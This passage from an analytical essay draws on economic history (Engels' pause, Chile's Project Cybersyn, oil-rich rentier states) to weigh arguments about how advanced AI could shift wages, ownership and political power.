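Cotton workers were only a small part of the workforce, so their losses might not have affected the average British worker. The economic historian Robert Allen compared wages with output for the whole country in *Engels' pause* (2009). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the period of stagnant wages after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in an 1845 book. Allen estimated that workers' share of national income fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to around half by the middle of the 19th, while the rate of profit doubled.

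Frey used Allen's comparison in a 2019 book as a warning about AI. Crafts thinks the warning is based on poor figures. Using Allen's own methods and price index, he calculates that output per worker rose 39% and real wages rose 18%. With newer estimates of national output for 1770 to 1840, he finds rises of 44% and 27%. Wages still lagged output per worker, but by much less than in Allen's comparison.

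Crafts also found that the labour share hardly changed over the long run, at 61% in 1770, 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860. Workers kept their share of national income even as their living standards fell behind, because cloth and other manufactured goods became cheaper relative to food. A mill owner cares how much cloth he has to sell to pay a worker, whereas the worker cares how much bread the wage will buy. Measured against the prices of what Britain produced, wages rose by 40% between 1770 and 1840, almost as fast as output per worker.

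Part of the gap may therefore have come from food prices, which were a political matter. Until 1846 the Corn Laws restricted grain imports, which kept bread expensive and protected the income of landowners, who dominated Parliament. Allen suspects that the Corn Laws were incidental, because his model can explain the trend in wages without them. But Crafts's figures are consistent with a larger role for the laws, because he attributes the difference between the two measures of wages entirely to relative prices.

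Industrialisation reduced landowners' share of national income more than any other group's. Crafts estimates that rents fell from 22% of national income in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860, while profits rose from 17% to 31%. Much economic power thus passed from one wealthy group to another without a prior change in who ruled. This was systemic change in the narrow sense, and it came with the technology, but factory owners were no more inclined than landowners to share their gains.

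The wage figures remain in dispute. Another economic historian, Gregory Clark, uses a different price index and finds that real wages rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, which would mean wages kept up with output. Allen and Crafts both reject his series, but Allen notes that even Clark's series shows some pause in wage growth.

### Population, capital and bargaining power

The simplest explanation is that Britain's population grew very fast. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) reason that because land was limited, each additional worker added less output than the one before. They estimated this effect from the Black Death, which killed much of England's population in the 14th century and made the survivors' labour scarce. In their simplest model, each 1% increase in population lowered real wages by about 0.7%. Productivity growth raised wages after 1600,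 but population growth brought them back down.

Their explanation mainly covers 1730 to 1800, because they use Clark's wage data for building workers, which rise sharply after 1800. Allen's pause is worst between 1800 and 1830, so the two accounts explain partly different decades. Both give population a large role. When Allen ran his model of the economy without population growth, the pause disappeared. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when real wages rose quickly, so population growth cannot be the whole explanation.

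Annual population growth rose from about 0.4% before 1770 to 1.1% over the next fifty years. Crafts estimates that, under pre-industrial conditions, the additional people would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead, real wages rose by 12%. New technology may therefore have spared workers a large loss even during the pause, a benefit that comparing wages with their 1770 level does not show. Crafts also finds that productivity grew slowly, so there were not yet large gains for workers to receive. Steam power, for example, added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830.

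Allen's explanation centres on capital, meaning machines, buildings and infrastructure. After 1800 new methods made workers more productive, but only with more equipment, and a growing industrial workforce also needed houses and towns. Firms could not easily substitute workers for capital. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between the two at about 0.2, so if wages rose by 10% relative to the cost of capital, firms would use only about 2% more capital per worker. Capital was therefore scarce, and its owners earned high profits.

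Workers saved almost nothing, so the investment had to come from owners. Allen estimated that owners saved 19.6% of profits and 13.8% of rents:

saving as a share of national income = 0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share

On his figures, profits rose from 25.9% of national income in 1800 to 38.5% in 1840, while rents fell from 18.3% to 12.5%. The formula then gives saving of 7.6% in 1800 and 9.3% in 1840. The higher saving paid for more mills, houses and railways. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to meet demand, and from then on higher productivity also raised wages.

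If Allen is right, inequality financed the investment that eventually ended it, and an early transfer of income to workers would have delayed the recovery. The model puts the turning point at about the right time without including votes or unions, which is a serious challenge to the power-first view. But it treats the owners' saving rate as fixed. Owners consumed about four fifths of their profits and an even larger part of their rents, so a government could in principle have moved some of that consumption to workers without reducing investment. Allen also fitted the model to a fall in the labour share from 68% in 1770 to 58% in 1860. If Crafts is right that the share fell by only about one percentage point, Allen fitted the model to a much larger fall than the one that occurred.

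Acemoglu and Johnson instead emphasise the lack of new tasks and of bargaining power. They say that new tasks became widespread only after about 1850, with railways and heavy industry. That date seems a little late. Crafts points out that as new kinds of work appeared, lower-middle-class families increased from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. Those jobs may have done little for a ruined Lancashire weaver, but they make it harder to argue that the economy as a whole produced few new tasks.

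The most likely account combines these causes. Rapid population growth and a shortage of capital held down average wages when productivity was growing slowly anyway. The weavers suffered far more than the average worker because their work lost its value and they had no other work to move into. Bargaining power probably affected how bad conditions became, but its effect on average wages is easier to judge from the recovery.

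### Votes, unions and the recovery of wages

If workers' pay depended on their political power, their pay should have risen after they gained more power. The table lists Allen's growth rates beside the main legal changes.

| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wages, growth per year | Changes in workers' legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% | Parliament bans unions generally in 1799 and 1800 |
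| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% | Parliament lifts the ban in 1824 but restricts unions again in 1825 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% | Many middle-class men gain the vote in 1832; factory acts limit children's work in 1833 and the hours of women and teenagers in 1847 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% | Many urban working men gain the vote in 1867 and rural ones in 1884; unions gain legal status in 1871 |

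Wages started to recover too early for the vote to have been the cause. In the series that Crafts uses, real wages exceeded their 1770 level by 14% in 1830, 27% in 1840 and 49% in 1850. Most working men could not vote until 1867 at the earliest. The reform of 1832 gave Manchester its first members of Parliament, but it mainly empowered men such as the factory owners. Parliament legalised unions in 1824, before the recovery, but wages hardly moved for the rest of that decade, and unions remained weak.

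The factory acts also came before most workers could vote. In 1833 Parliament restricted child labour and appointed inspectors to enforce the rules. Competition had given mill owners no reason to stop hiring young children, so this improvement required government action, but not a prior change in who governed. Fear of unrest after the Manchester killings may still have made the men in power more willing to act.

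The timing fits the power-first view better after 1860, when wages grew faster than output per worker. Working men gained votes and unions gained legal protection in the same decades. But national figures cannot separate the effects of these changes from those of cheap American grain, which was lowering food prices, or from the rise in labour's share that Allen's model predicts without any change in the law.

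Until 1875, British employers could have workers criminally prosecuted for leaving a job in breach of contract. *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (Naidu and Yuchtman, 2013) found that prosecutions became more common when demand for textiles, iron and coal rose, which was when workers had most to gain by changing jobs. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in the counties that had seen more prosecutions. Wages also began to respond more strongly to demand for labour.

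This is good evidence that a legal change raised pay without any new technology. Naidu and Yuchtman also argue that the old law had supported contracts with lower but steadier wages, so part of the increase may have compensated workers for greater risk. Average wages had begun to rise around 1840, while the law was still in force. Legal power therefore influenced how much workers received, but the order of events does not support the claim that they could gain nothing until they had it.

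### What carries over to AI

Acemoglu and Johnson infer that higher productivity from AI will not automatically raise wages. They argue that employers and developers can choose what to build. AI that mainly replaces workers would repeat the weavers' experience, and AI that watches workers minute by minute would weaken their bargaining position, as the factories did. AI could instead give people better information and let them take on harder work. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* gives an example from the economist David Autor. Clinicians with no experience of lung ultrasound used an AI tool to obtain high-quality images, which is usually a doctor's job.

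The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) repeats that even with helpful tools, workers would still need political and bargaining power to secure their share. British wages began to recover before most workers had such power, so the British record supports a milder version of this claim, but it gives no reason to expect a quick recovery.

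All of these lessons depend on employers still needing people for something. The economist Anton Korinek, quoted in Knowable Magazine, argues that AI able to do any cognitive task could leave few economic roles for humans. Ricardo's case for welcoming machinery relied on the claim in his chapter that it "cannot be worked without the assistance of men". In a letter of June 1821 he dropped that assumption and concluded that if machines could do all the work people do, there would be no demand for labour.

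The wage recovery Allen describes would not happen, for the same reason. A Victorian investor who built a second mill had to find people to run it, so capital accumulation eventually raised wages. An investor who built a second datacentre for such an AI would be adding capital and labour at once. The elasticity of substitution between them would be very high instead of 0.2, and owners could reinvest their profits for decades without raising anyone's pay. New tasks would not raise wages either, because the AI could do those too.

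Strikes would also cost employers little, so people would have to rely on votes and legal rights, and perhaps on a government that no longer needed their taxes. The British case cannot show how well votes and legal rights would protect them, because British workers won these while employers still depended on their labour. The handloom weavers come closest to a group that had lost its economic value. They repeatedly petitioned Parliament, which set up committees to investigate, but their pay did not recover, and by 1850 only 43,000 remained.

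Yet a society with such an AI could support its people far more easily than Britain in 1820 could have supported its weavers. Korinek suggests that governments may eventually need to pay a universal basic income. If output grew tenfold, a 10% tax would raise as much as the whole economy had produced before.

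## Chile's Project Cybersyn: a change of power before the technology

In the early 1970s, Chile tried the reverse of what happened in Britain, where the machines arrived before workers could vote. A socialist government took over the country's main industries and then commissioned a computer system, Project Cybersyn, to help manage them.

Before 1970, foreign multinationals and a small class of wealthy Chileans owned much of the country's industry. Salvador Allende won that year's presidential election promising to transfer this property to the state by constitutional means. The historian Eden Medina reports in *Project Cybersyn* that by the end of 1971 Allende's government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the most important industries. By then factory workers' real wages had risen by an average of 30%, and the economy had grown by 7.7% in a year.

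Workers received these gains soon after the change of government and before any new technology, as the power-first view would predict. It is less clear whether the gains could have lasted. The government had raised demand by giving people more money to spend, so prices would rise unless production caught up. Inflation later ran out of control, but the United States was also cutting off Chile's aid and credit, and nobody can say how the policy would have fared without that.

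### An invitation to a management consultant

The state now had dozens of companies to run. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer who held the third-highest post in the state development agency, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, for advice. Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves through communication and feedback. Much of his writing was about how a company can stay stable without its head office making every decision for its parts.

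Beer's methods had reached Chile under earlier governments. Medina (2014), in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*, reports that the Chilean steel industry hired Beer's consultancy in 1962, and that Flores learned cybernetics while working for it as a student. So the change of power gave an existing business method a new purpose.

Beer explained his plan to Allende on 12 November 1971. It used a five-level model of organisation based on the human nervous system, which Allende, who had trained as a pathologist, followed easily. Allende insisted that the system be decentralised and anti-bureaucratic and that workers take part in it. When Beer reached the top level, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said "at last, the people". The story comes from Beer and his interpreter, so it is better evidence of the supporters' hopes for the project than of what they built.

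### From the factory floor to the operations room

The design had four parts:

- A network of telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines and similar links, would connect the factories to Santiago. The state telecommunications company had 400 of them in storage, bought by the previous government and never installed.
- Statistical software called Cyberstride would check the factories' figures for signs of trouble.
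- An economic simulator would let officials try out long-term policies before adopting them.
- An operations room would display the results to the people making decisions.

Suppose a spinning mill normally produces between 9 and 11 tonnes of yarn a day. Each day it sends its output by telex to Santiago, where staff enter the figure into the only mainframe computer available to the project. One day the figure is 8 tonnes, which might be a single bad day or the start of a lasting fall. The software uses Bayesian forecasting to estimate the probability of each explanation, and revises the estimates as new figures arrive.

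Say that nine low figures in ten turn out to be single bad days. If the mill has merely had a bad day, the chance of another low figure tomorrow is 5%. If output has really fallen, the chance is 80%. When tomorrow's figure is low too, the probability of a lasting fall becomes

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

The probability has risen from 10% to 64% in one day, so the mill now deserves attention. Beer's design gave the mill some time to fix the problem before the alert went to the next level up. If the alert reached the top, officials in the operations room could, for example, send the mill more cotton. They would no longer have to search long printed reports of monthly or yearly data, and they could ignore factories that were running normally.

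Little of this was ready in time. In March 1972 the state computer agency produced the first results from a temporary version of the software, written in London by the consulting firm Arthur Andersen. The permanent version required specialists to study every nationalised enterprise, choose which figures to monitor and set an acceptable range for each. The simulator was at an early stage, and Allende visited a prototype of the operations room only at the end of the year. The government never completely implemented the system (Medina, 2011, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*).

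### The strikes and the coup

In October 1972 thousands of truck owners went on strike, intending to stop the economy and prepare the way for a coup. The government responded by extending the telex network beyond industry to cover the length of the country, more than 5,000 kilometres. Beer estimated that it carried 2,000 messages a day. Officials used the messages to find out which roads were open and where the government's own trucks were, and to send fuel and raw materials where people needed them most. Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive.

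Fast communication helped the government withstand the truck owners' strike, and the forecasting software had little to do with it. The network also made the government less dependent on the truck owners. Any government with the same network could have used it in the same way. These strikers were property owners trying to bring down an elected president, but the network would also have helped a different government defeat a strike by badly paid drivers.

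Flores and Beer drew opposite lessons from the October strike. Flores still found the system useful but decided that it could not deal with inflation, falling copper prices, hoarding or the threat of violence. Beer wanted to extend it from production to distribution and consumption. The truck owners' renewed strike in August 1973 supported Flores's view. The network still helped to locate trucks and open roads, but it could not protect drivers from physical attack, and 20 people had died by the middle of the month. Days before the coup, Allende asked for the operations room to be moved into the presidential palace. The armed forces attacked the palace on 11 September, and Allende was dead by early afternoon. The coup ended both his government and the project.

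The change of power that preceded Cybersyn was incomplete. Allende's government held the factories and mines, while its opponents had most of the trucks, much of the press, foreign support and eventually the army. Chile was also short of foreign currency for imports, so Beer's team was relieved to find the 400 telex machines in 1972. A government that took AI companies into public ownership would face a similar problem if it depended on foreign suppliers for chips.

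### Whether workers gained any say

Beer told an audience in February 1973 that he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power". He called his systems the people's tools and said his team had designed them in consultation with workers. He wanted workers to control Cybersyn, have access to the operations room, and build the models of their own factories, since they knew the factories best. He also helped design controls that people could use without knowing how to type.

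But Medina dates these proposals to the months after the October strike, when the project had less than a year left. The original plan assigned the factory studies to operations research specialists, who would decide which figures mattered and what counted as normal. This was the stage when workers could have influenced what the government noticed. For instance, specialists who track yarn per day will notice a broken machine but may miss an exhausting shift. The evidence suggests that workers were promised control but gained very little of it.

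Workers had more success with strikes than with Cybersyn. On the eve of May Day 1971, before Beer had received his invitation, workers at the Yarur mill, the largest textile factory in Latin America, struck to demand that the government nationalise it. The strike put pressure on the government and upset its plan for an orderly transition. According to Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024), a small faction of officials used the confusion to promote their computer system and strengthen their own position in the coalition. The article calls Cybersyn "a masterful branding effort" and denies that it was a road to socialism. That seems harsh, since the network carried essential messages during two strikes, but it is a fair judgement of the claims about workers' power.

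### The case for changing owners first

Supporters of public ownership draw a more hopeful lesson from Chile. Allende's government wanted to run public factories for the benefit of the population, so it commissioned a system that private owners had no reason to build. On this argument, AI built for profit will be used for profit, and it will be put to better uses only after its ownership changes. Srinivasan's complaint that effective altruists do not challenge existing power suggests a similar conclusion.

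Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff took the argument furthest in *Inhuman Power* (2019), a Marxist book on AI and capitalism. They argue that AI on its present course would allow capital to make human workers obsolete, and that only a communist revolution can prevent this. Their prediction about workers resembles Ricardo's 1821 letter about machines that do all the work. The claim that only revolution can prevent it needs much more support, because they would have to rule out heavy taxation, public shareholdings and a guaranteed income, each of which existing democracies could in principle adopt.

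The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, makes a less sweeping case in *Artificial Power* (2025). It argues that a few dominant firms took over AI and that their way of doing business also "constituted" the field. Around 2012, researchers found that they could improve models substantially simply by using more data and computing power. The largest technology companies already had both, so they hired the leading researchers and became a dominant presence at the main conferences. Building ever larger models then became the normal way to do AI, which suited the firms that could afford it. The institute concludes that people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society instead of whether ChatGPT is useful.

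This history explains why the same few companies remain ahead, but it cannot show that different owners would have built something smaller. The institute itself says that larger models performed substantially better, so a public laboratory that wanted the best model would have faced the same costs and might have built the same datacentres.

The institute also says that companies and governments consistently use AI in ways that make ordinary people's lives worse. It cites automated decisions in hiring, banking and immigration enforcement, and a New York City project that cost millions of dollars without delivering real benefits. These cases show that powerful organisations can use AI against people who have no way to refuse it, but not that this is typical. The clinicians who obtained good lung scans with an AI tool are an example of a beneficial use.

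Part of the institute's case has become less convincing since 2025, when it called the industry a bubble with no profitable uses in sight and hoped this weakness would make the companies' power easier to break. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) puts the company's annualized revenue at about what the whole company was worth in early 2025. High revenue doesn't guarantee profit, so the bubble may still burst. But if customers keep paying on this scale, the institute's concern about concentrated power becomes more serious and its hope of an early collapse less realistic.

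### Whether new owners would be enough

Some socialists think a change of ownership would leave the main problem in place. The writer Evgeny Morozov, who made a podcast series about Cybersyn, argues in The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* that the left usually treats technology as a neutral tool that better owners could redirect. He thinks a language model already reflects its makers' choices. For example, a company chose to present it as a conversation partner, which encourages attachment, and its safety rules follow a particular idea of politeness. A government that nationalised the company would inherit these choices.

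He also argues that people form their values partly by using a technology, so no committee could settle the right goals in advance. Chatbots became part of everyday life without a vote, and millions of users are now working out by trial and error what they think of them. A socialism that waits to direct a finished technology, he writes, "will always arrive too late". He wants cities, cooperatives and social movements to run their own AI projects now, with real resources, and drop the ones that fail. A city might train an open model on public documents and let residents set the rules for its use in schools and clinics.

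His main target was the economist Aaron Benanav, who has proposed that elected boards of workers, consumers and experts decide on large investments. Benanav replies in *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, published in The Ideas Letter, that experiments cost money and somebody has to choose between them. He imagines an education system with 100 million points to invest in a year. A custom AI system for one school district might cost 20 to 30 million of those points, leaving less for other schools. At present, a few venture capitalists, executives and state officials make such choices. Benanav wants to open them to everyone, so for him control of investment is the power that has to change.

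Morozov, in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, answers that Benanav describes the new institutions in great detail but says almost nothing about how anyone would win them. This is a good objection, and it applies to most versions of the power-first view. Benanav is right about scarcity, though. Small projects can use existing models, but training a competitive one takes a great deal of money, and the people who control that money can refuse to provide it. Benanav's approach would change more if it ever happened, but Morozov's can start sooner.

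### The new rulers and the time available

Both proposals assume that the new decision-makers would share power, and Chileans disagreed about this at the time. Allende's opponents said that Cybersyn was a form of surveillance that would increase government control. They had an obvious motive, but anarchists, who did not want to restore the old owners, later made a similar objection. Fifth Estate's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2015) points out that officials could use such a system to change quotas, reroute materials and work around difficult workers. On this reading, individuals were free only as long as they did not disturb the state.

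Nothing in Chile's short experiment proves that Allende would have abused the system, and he had committed himself to elections and civil liberties. But a network that carries every factory's daily output to one computer is just as useful to a president who has made no such commitment, and in this respect it resembles Winner's atomic bomb. Public ownership of AI would therefore need separate protections, such as courts that can overrule the government and unions that can still strike.

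Winning power through elections can also take decades. Allende entered Congress in 1937 and won the presidency 33 years later, by 1.3% of the vote. If transformative AI arrives within a decade, a movement that starts now and follows the same route would probably win too late to decide who controls the technology.

Defenders of the power-first view can answer that if AI will eventually take away people's bargaining power, people should hurry to use it while they still have it. This is reasonable, but it favours measures that an existing government could pass within a few years, such as antitrust action or a public stake in AI companies, over a complete change of ownership. Allende's government had less than three years, and Beer's team had 22 months between his arrival and the coup.

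## Oil revenue as a model for income from AI

Allende's government needed workers to run the mines and factories it had taken over, and they could strike if it disappointed them. Some governments depend on their people much less. A country that exports oil can pay its soldiers and officials from the proceeds, even if most of its citizens earn too little to tax. Political scientists call a state that gets most of its revenue this way a rentier state. "Rent" here means the income left after production costs. If a barrel of oil costs $20 to extract and sells for $70, the rent is $50.

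A state that lives on oil revenue instead of taxes has less reason to invest in its citizens. If a government spends £1 million on a school and the pupils earn an extra £5 million over their lives as a result, a 30% income tax eventually brings back £1.5 million. An oil-funded government with no income tax gets nothing back. Its leaders may still build the school because they care about the children or fear the parents.

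The resource curse is economists' term for the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow slowly and stay poor. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could do to most countries what oil and minerals have done to some. Unlike many forecasts about AI, this one can draw on decades of evidence, though economists and political scientists disagree about what the evidence means.

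### Norway, Equatorial Guinea and Oman

Norway found its first large oil field in 1969. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with competent officials, little corruption, working courts and a critical press, according to the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote. The state has invested its oil income in a fund for the country as a whole. By April 2025 the fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian.

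Equatorial Guinea became a major oil producer in the 1990s under Teodoro Obiang, an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Between 1995 and 2014 its income from natural resources was slightly over $8,000 per person a year, but the president's small entourage kept control of the money. Most people remained extremely poor. In 2010 the death rate among young children was 109 per 1,000, compared with an average of 89 in sub-Saharan Africa.

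Oman complicates the obvious explanation, which is that Norway had good institutions before it had oil. Like Equatorial Guinea, Oman was an autocracy, and the two had about the same resource income per person. Yet Sultan Qaboos expanded public services quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. The comparison is a little unfair to Equatorial Guinea because Oman's oil money arrived decades earlier, but the gap is very large. These figures come from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Such a threat gave Qaboos a reason to keep Omanis content even though they could not vote him out.

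Norway is also less of a rentier state than its fund suggests. Oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norway still relies on its people to work and pay taxes, so we can't learn from it how even a very good democracy would treat citizens it had no economic use for.

### Institutions and growth in 87 countries

Examples from three countries can be found to support almost any theory. In *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006) used a much larger group of countries to test whether the quality of institutions explains which resource-rich countries prosper.

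In their model, entrepreneurs either produce goods or "grab", which means using their time to obtain a share of the resource money, for instance by cultivating corrupt officials. Institutional quality is the amount of resource money a producer gets for every pound a grabber gets. At 0, grabbers take all the resource money, and at 1 they get no more of it than producers do. When institutions are poor and resource income rises, entrepreneurs leave production for grabbing. The remaining producers then lose customers, which makes production even less attractive. Income from production can therefore fall by more than the new resource money adds, which lowers national income.

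Everyone keeps producing as long as institutional quality is at least

resource income / (resource income + profits if everyone produces)

If resource income is 40 and those profits are 60, the threshold is 40/100, or 0.4. If resource income doubles to 80, the threshold rises to 80/140, or 0.57. A country whose institutions score 0.5 would cope with an income of 40 but not 80, so larger windfalls require better institutions.

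To test this, Mehlum and colleagues compared the growth of income per person in 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They measured resources by the share of raw materials and farm products exported in national income in 1970. For institutions they used an index from 0 to 1 that averages ratings of the rule of law, the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risks that a government will seize property or break contracts. They also allowed for each country's initial income, openness to trade and investment. Their regression included an interaction term (resources multiplied by institutional quality), which lets the effect of resources differ between well-governed and badly governed countries. They estimated that

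effect of resources on annual growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

Nigeria's institutions score 0.31, so a resource share of 100% would change its annual growth by −14.34 + 15.40 × 0.31 = −9.57 percentage points. Extra resource exports worth 10% of national income would therefore lower annual growth by 0.96 points. After 25 years, the average Nigerian would be about a fifth poorer than without them. Norway's institutions score 0.96, and the same increase would raise its growth by only 0.04 points a year. The effect becomes positive at a score of 0.93, which 15 of the 87 countries reach.

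Farmland is harder to loot than a mine, so Mehlum and colleagues also ran the regression with mineral production alone. The two numbers in the formula became −17.71 and 29.43, and the turning point fell to 0.60. The table applies both versions of the formula to four countries.

| Country | Institutional quality | Effect on annual growth of extra resource exports worth 10% of national income | Effect on annual growth of extra mineral production worth 10% of national income |
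|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.31 | −0.96 points | −0.86 points |
| Venezuela | 0.56 | −0.57 points | −0.12 points |
| Botswana | 0.70 | −0.36 points | +0.29 points |
| Norway | 0.96 | +0.04 points | +1.05 points |

Botswana has grown very fast on diamonds, and Mehlum and colleagues credit its good institutions. But the main version of their formula implies that resources slowed Botswana's growth, and only the version for minerals supports their explanation. Their results are more reliable for very weak and very strong states than for those in between.

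Nearly all the countries above 0.93 were already rich, so the index may partly measure wealth. Growth may also have improved institutions, since one of the ratings used, for the rule of law, dates from 1982, well into the period studied. The authors cite later tests designed to rule this out, but in one with fewer countries, some results were no longer statistically significant. *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), a companion paper by the same economists, considers whether resources can also damage institutions, in which case they would both slow growth in badly governed countries and make their institutions worse.

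The study is fairly good evidence that the institutions a country has when the money arrives affect how fast it grows. It doesn't measure who receives the income or whether people can remove their rulers.

### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

Many political scientists believed that oil helps dictatorships survive, because a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and pay supporters generously. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that these researchers had drawn the wrong conclusion from comparisons between countries. A country that has always had a weak government may have attracted little industry, so that oil dominates its economy, and the government's weakness may also have kept the country a dictatorship. Oil and dictatorship would then go together even if neither caused the other.

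Haber and Menaldo assembled data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself as its resource income rose and fell. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they found only eight where more resource income seemed to go with less democracy. In 19 it went with more democracy, and the other 26 had no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse of this kind.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) replied using the same data. They first objected that a country's own past is the wrong comparison. Many countries without oil became far more democratic after the 1970s, while oil producers became only slightly more so. If oil money let a dictatorship avoid free elections that it would otherwise have held in 1990, Haber and Menaldo's method would show no harm, because the country was no less democratic than before.

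Andersen and Ross also argued that oil's effect on democracy had changed. Before the 1970s, a few large Western companies took most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often if only the larger producers count as having oil.

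The reply is convincing on the first point, but the size of the effect is less certain. On a democracy scale from 0 to 100, Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score over five years by one point if the change came in 1980, or by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. They also say they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause, though the timing fits.

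If Andersen and Ross are right, oil became a threat to democracy when governments took it over from private companies. This counts against nationalising AI but does not rule it out. Norway is a democracy whose government collects most of the income from its oil, and other studies that Andersen and Ross cite find that oil prolongs autocracies but has no average effect on democracies. Public ownership seems to strengthen whoever governs, so it matters a great deal whether voters can replace them.

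### The intelligence curse, premise by premise

Drago and Laine apply this reasoning to an economy in which AI does most of the work. Their argument has six steps.

1. States and companies look after people for two reasons: people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power, through votes or revolt.
2. AI and robots will come to do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people.
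3. Income will then go to those who own AI, energy, land and factories, and governments will live on taxes from these owners.
4. Spending on education, wages or welfare will no longer bring a return.
5. Over time, institutions follow their incentives, because those that don't will lose to competitors.
6. So unless people change the incentives, powerful organisations will stop investing in everyone else.

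For the second step, Drago and Laine imagine an AI system in 2030 that completes tasks 20% faster and 10% better than a company's junior employees and costs $10,000 a year for each one it replaces. The company first stops hiring juniors, then dismisses those it has. As the systems improve, automation moves up through management until only the top executives remain, or nobody. They concede that regulation, unions, high costs and cautious managers could slow this down, and that physical jobs would last longer. In a later interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Drago also discusses tacit knowledge, which workers have never written down, as a barrier to automation.

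The fourth step addresses the common objection that people will always want humans in certain jobs. Parents may well prefer a human teacher, but someone has to pay for the school. Parents with no income can't, and a government that gains nothing by educating their children has little reason to.

The fifth step relies on history, including an example about weapons that Drago and Laine take from McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of warriors could have bronze weapons, which concentrated power among them. Iron later made it possible to arm whole armies, after which power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. This example supports Drago and Laine's claim that technology changes whom rulers need. But the change took centuries, so it doesn't show that a modern democracy would abandon its citizens within a few years of automating their jobs.

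They expect AI to be a worse curse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives a sensible ruler a reason to educate people for other work, but AI keeps improving. An oil state also needs soldiers, police and officials. If AI replaced them, as Amodei also warns, a government would have little to fear from a revolt, and states could no longer follow Oman's path.

Drago and Laine are less persuasive about votes, which they include in the first step. An electorate without jobs could still vote to tax AI companies and give everyone an income. They reply that a country might fall behind its rivals by doing this. Suppose two economies would each grow by 20% a year if they reinvested as much as they could, and one of them accepts 18% to support its people. After ten years it would be about 15% smaller than its rival, a gap it could probably tolerate. After fifty years it would be less than half the size.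 Generous countries could therefore end up at a serious disadvantage, but a democracy would have decades to make an agreement with its rivals or find another solution.

Unlike many predictions about AI, this one includes a sign to look for. Drago and Laine think the curse will be taking hold when government revenue looks more like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's. In 2022, company taxes provided 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For them to reach 30% of revenue while other revenue stayed the same, they would have to more than triple. This would be easy to notice, but it could also happen because voters had decided to tax companies heavily and spend the money on themselves. A fall in what governments spend on people who don't work would be a better warning.

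### Changing the technology to change the incentives

Drago and Laine accept most of the premises of the power-first view, but they don't conclude that ownership or government has to change before AI arrives. They think institutional reforms would be unstable if incentives stayed bad, so they also want people to build different technology. They propose three kinds of action, which they call avert, diffuse and democratise.

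"Avert" means preventing disasters that would give governments an excuse to take control of AI. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, for example, the public might accept emergency powers that governments would never give up. Drago and Laine therefore want laboratories to screen DNA orders, cities to monitor wastewater for new diseases, and programmers to use AI to rewrite insecure software. They ask governments to fund such projects on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID vaccines. They oppose proposals for a global authority that could stop AI development, because such a body would itself concentrate power.

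"Diffuse" means that in the short term, developers should build tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them. It also means that in the long term, everyone should have AI systems that pursue their users' goals, and a share in the ownership and control of the AI economy. "Democratise" means bringing institutions closer to the people they serve.

Competition is a problem for the short-term part. Drago and Laine argue that a company that keeps its junior employees out of kindness will lose to one that automates their jobs. A company that buys tools to help its employees would presumably lose too, once full automation became cheaper. Drago and Laine accept that people will rarely be able to compete with AI in the end, so the tools can only delay that outcome. How people fare then depends on whether ownership has already spread, because a worker with an excellent AI assistant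 but no share in the companies would be in much the same position as a worker with no assistant.

Making AI widely available could also help people who want to misuse it, a tension Drago discusses in the Future of Life Institute interview. He has a commercial interest in the question because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which promotes a privacy-preserving approach to AI. Regardless of this interest, his proposals need an answer to the ownership problem.

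### Losing influence without anyone taking it

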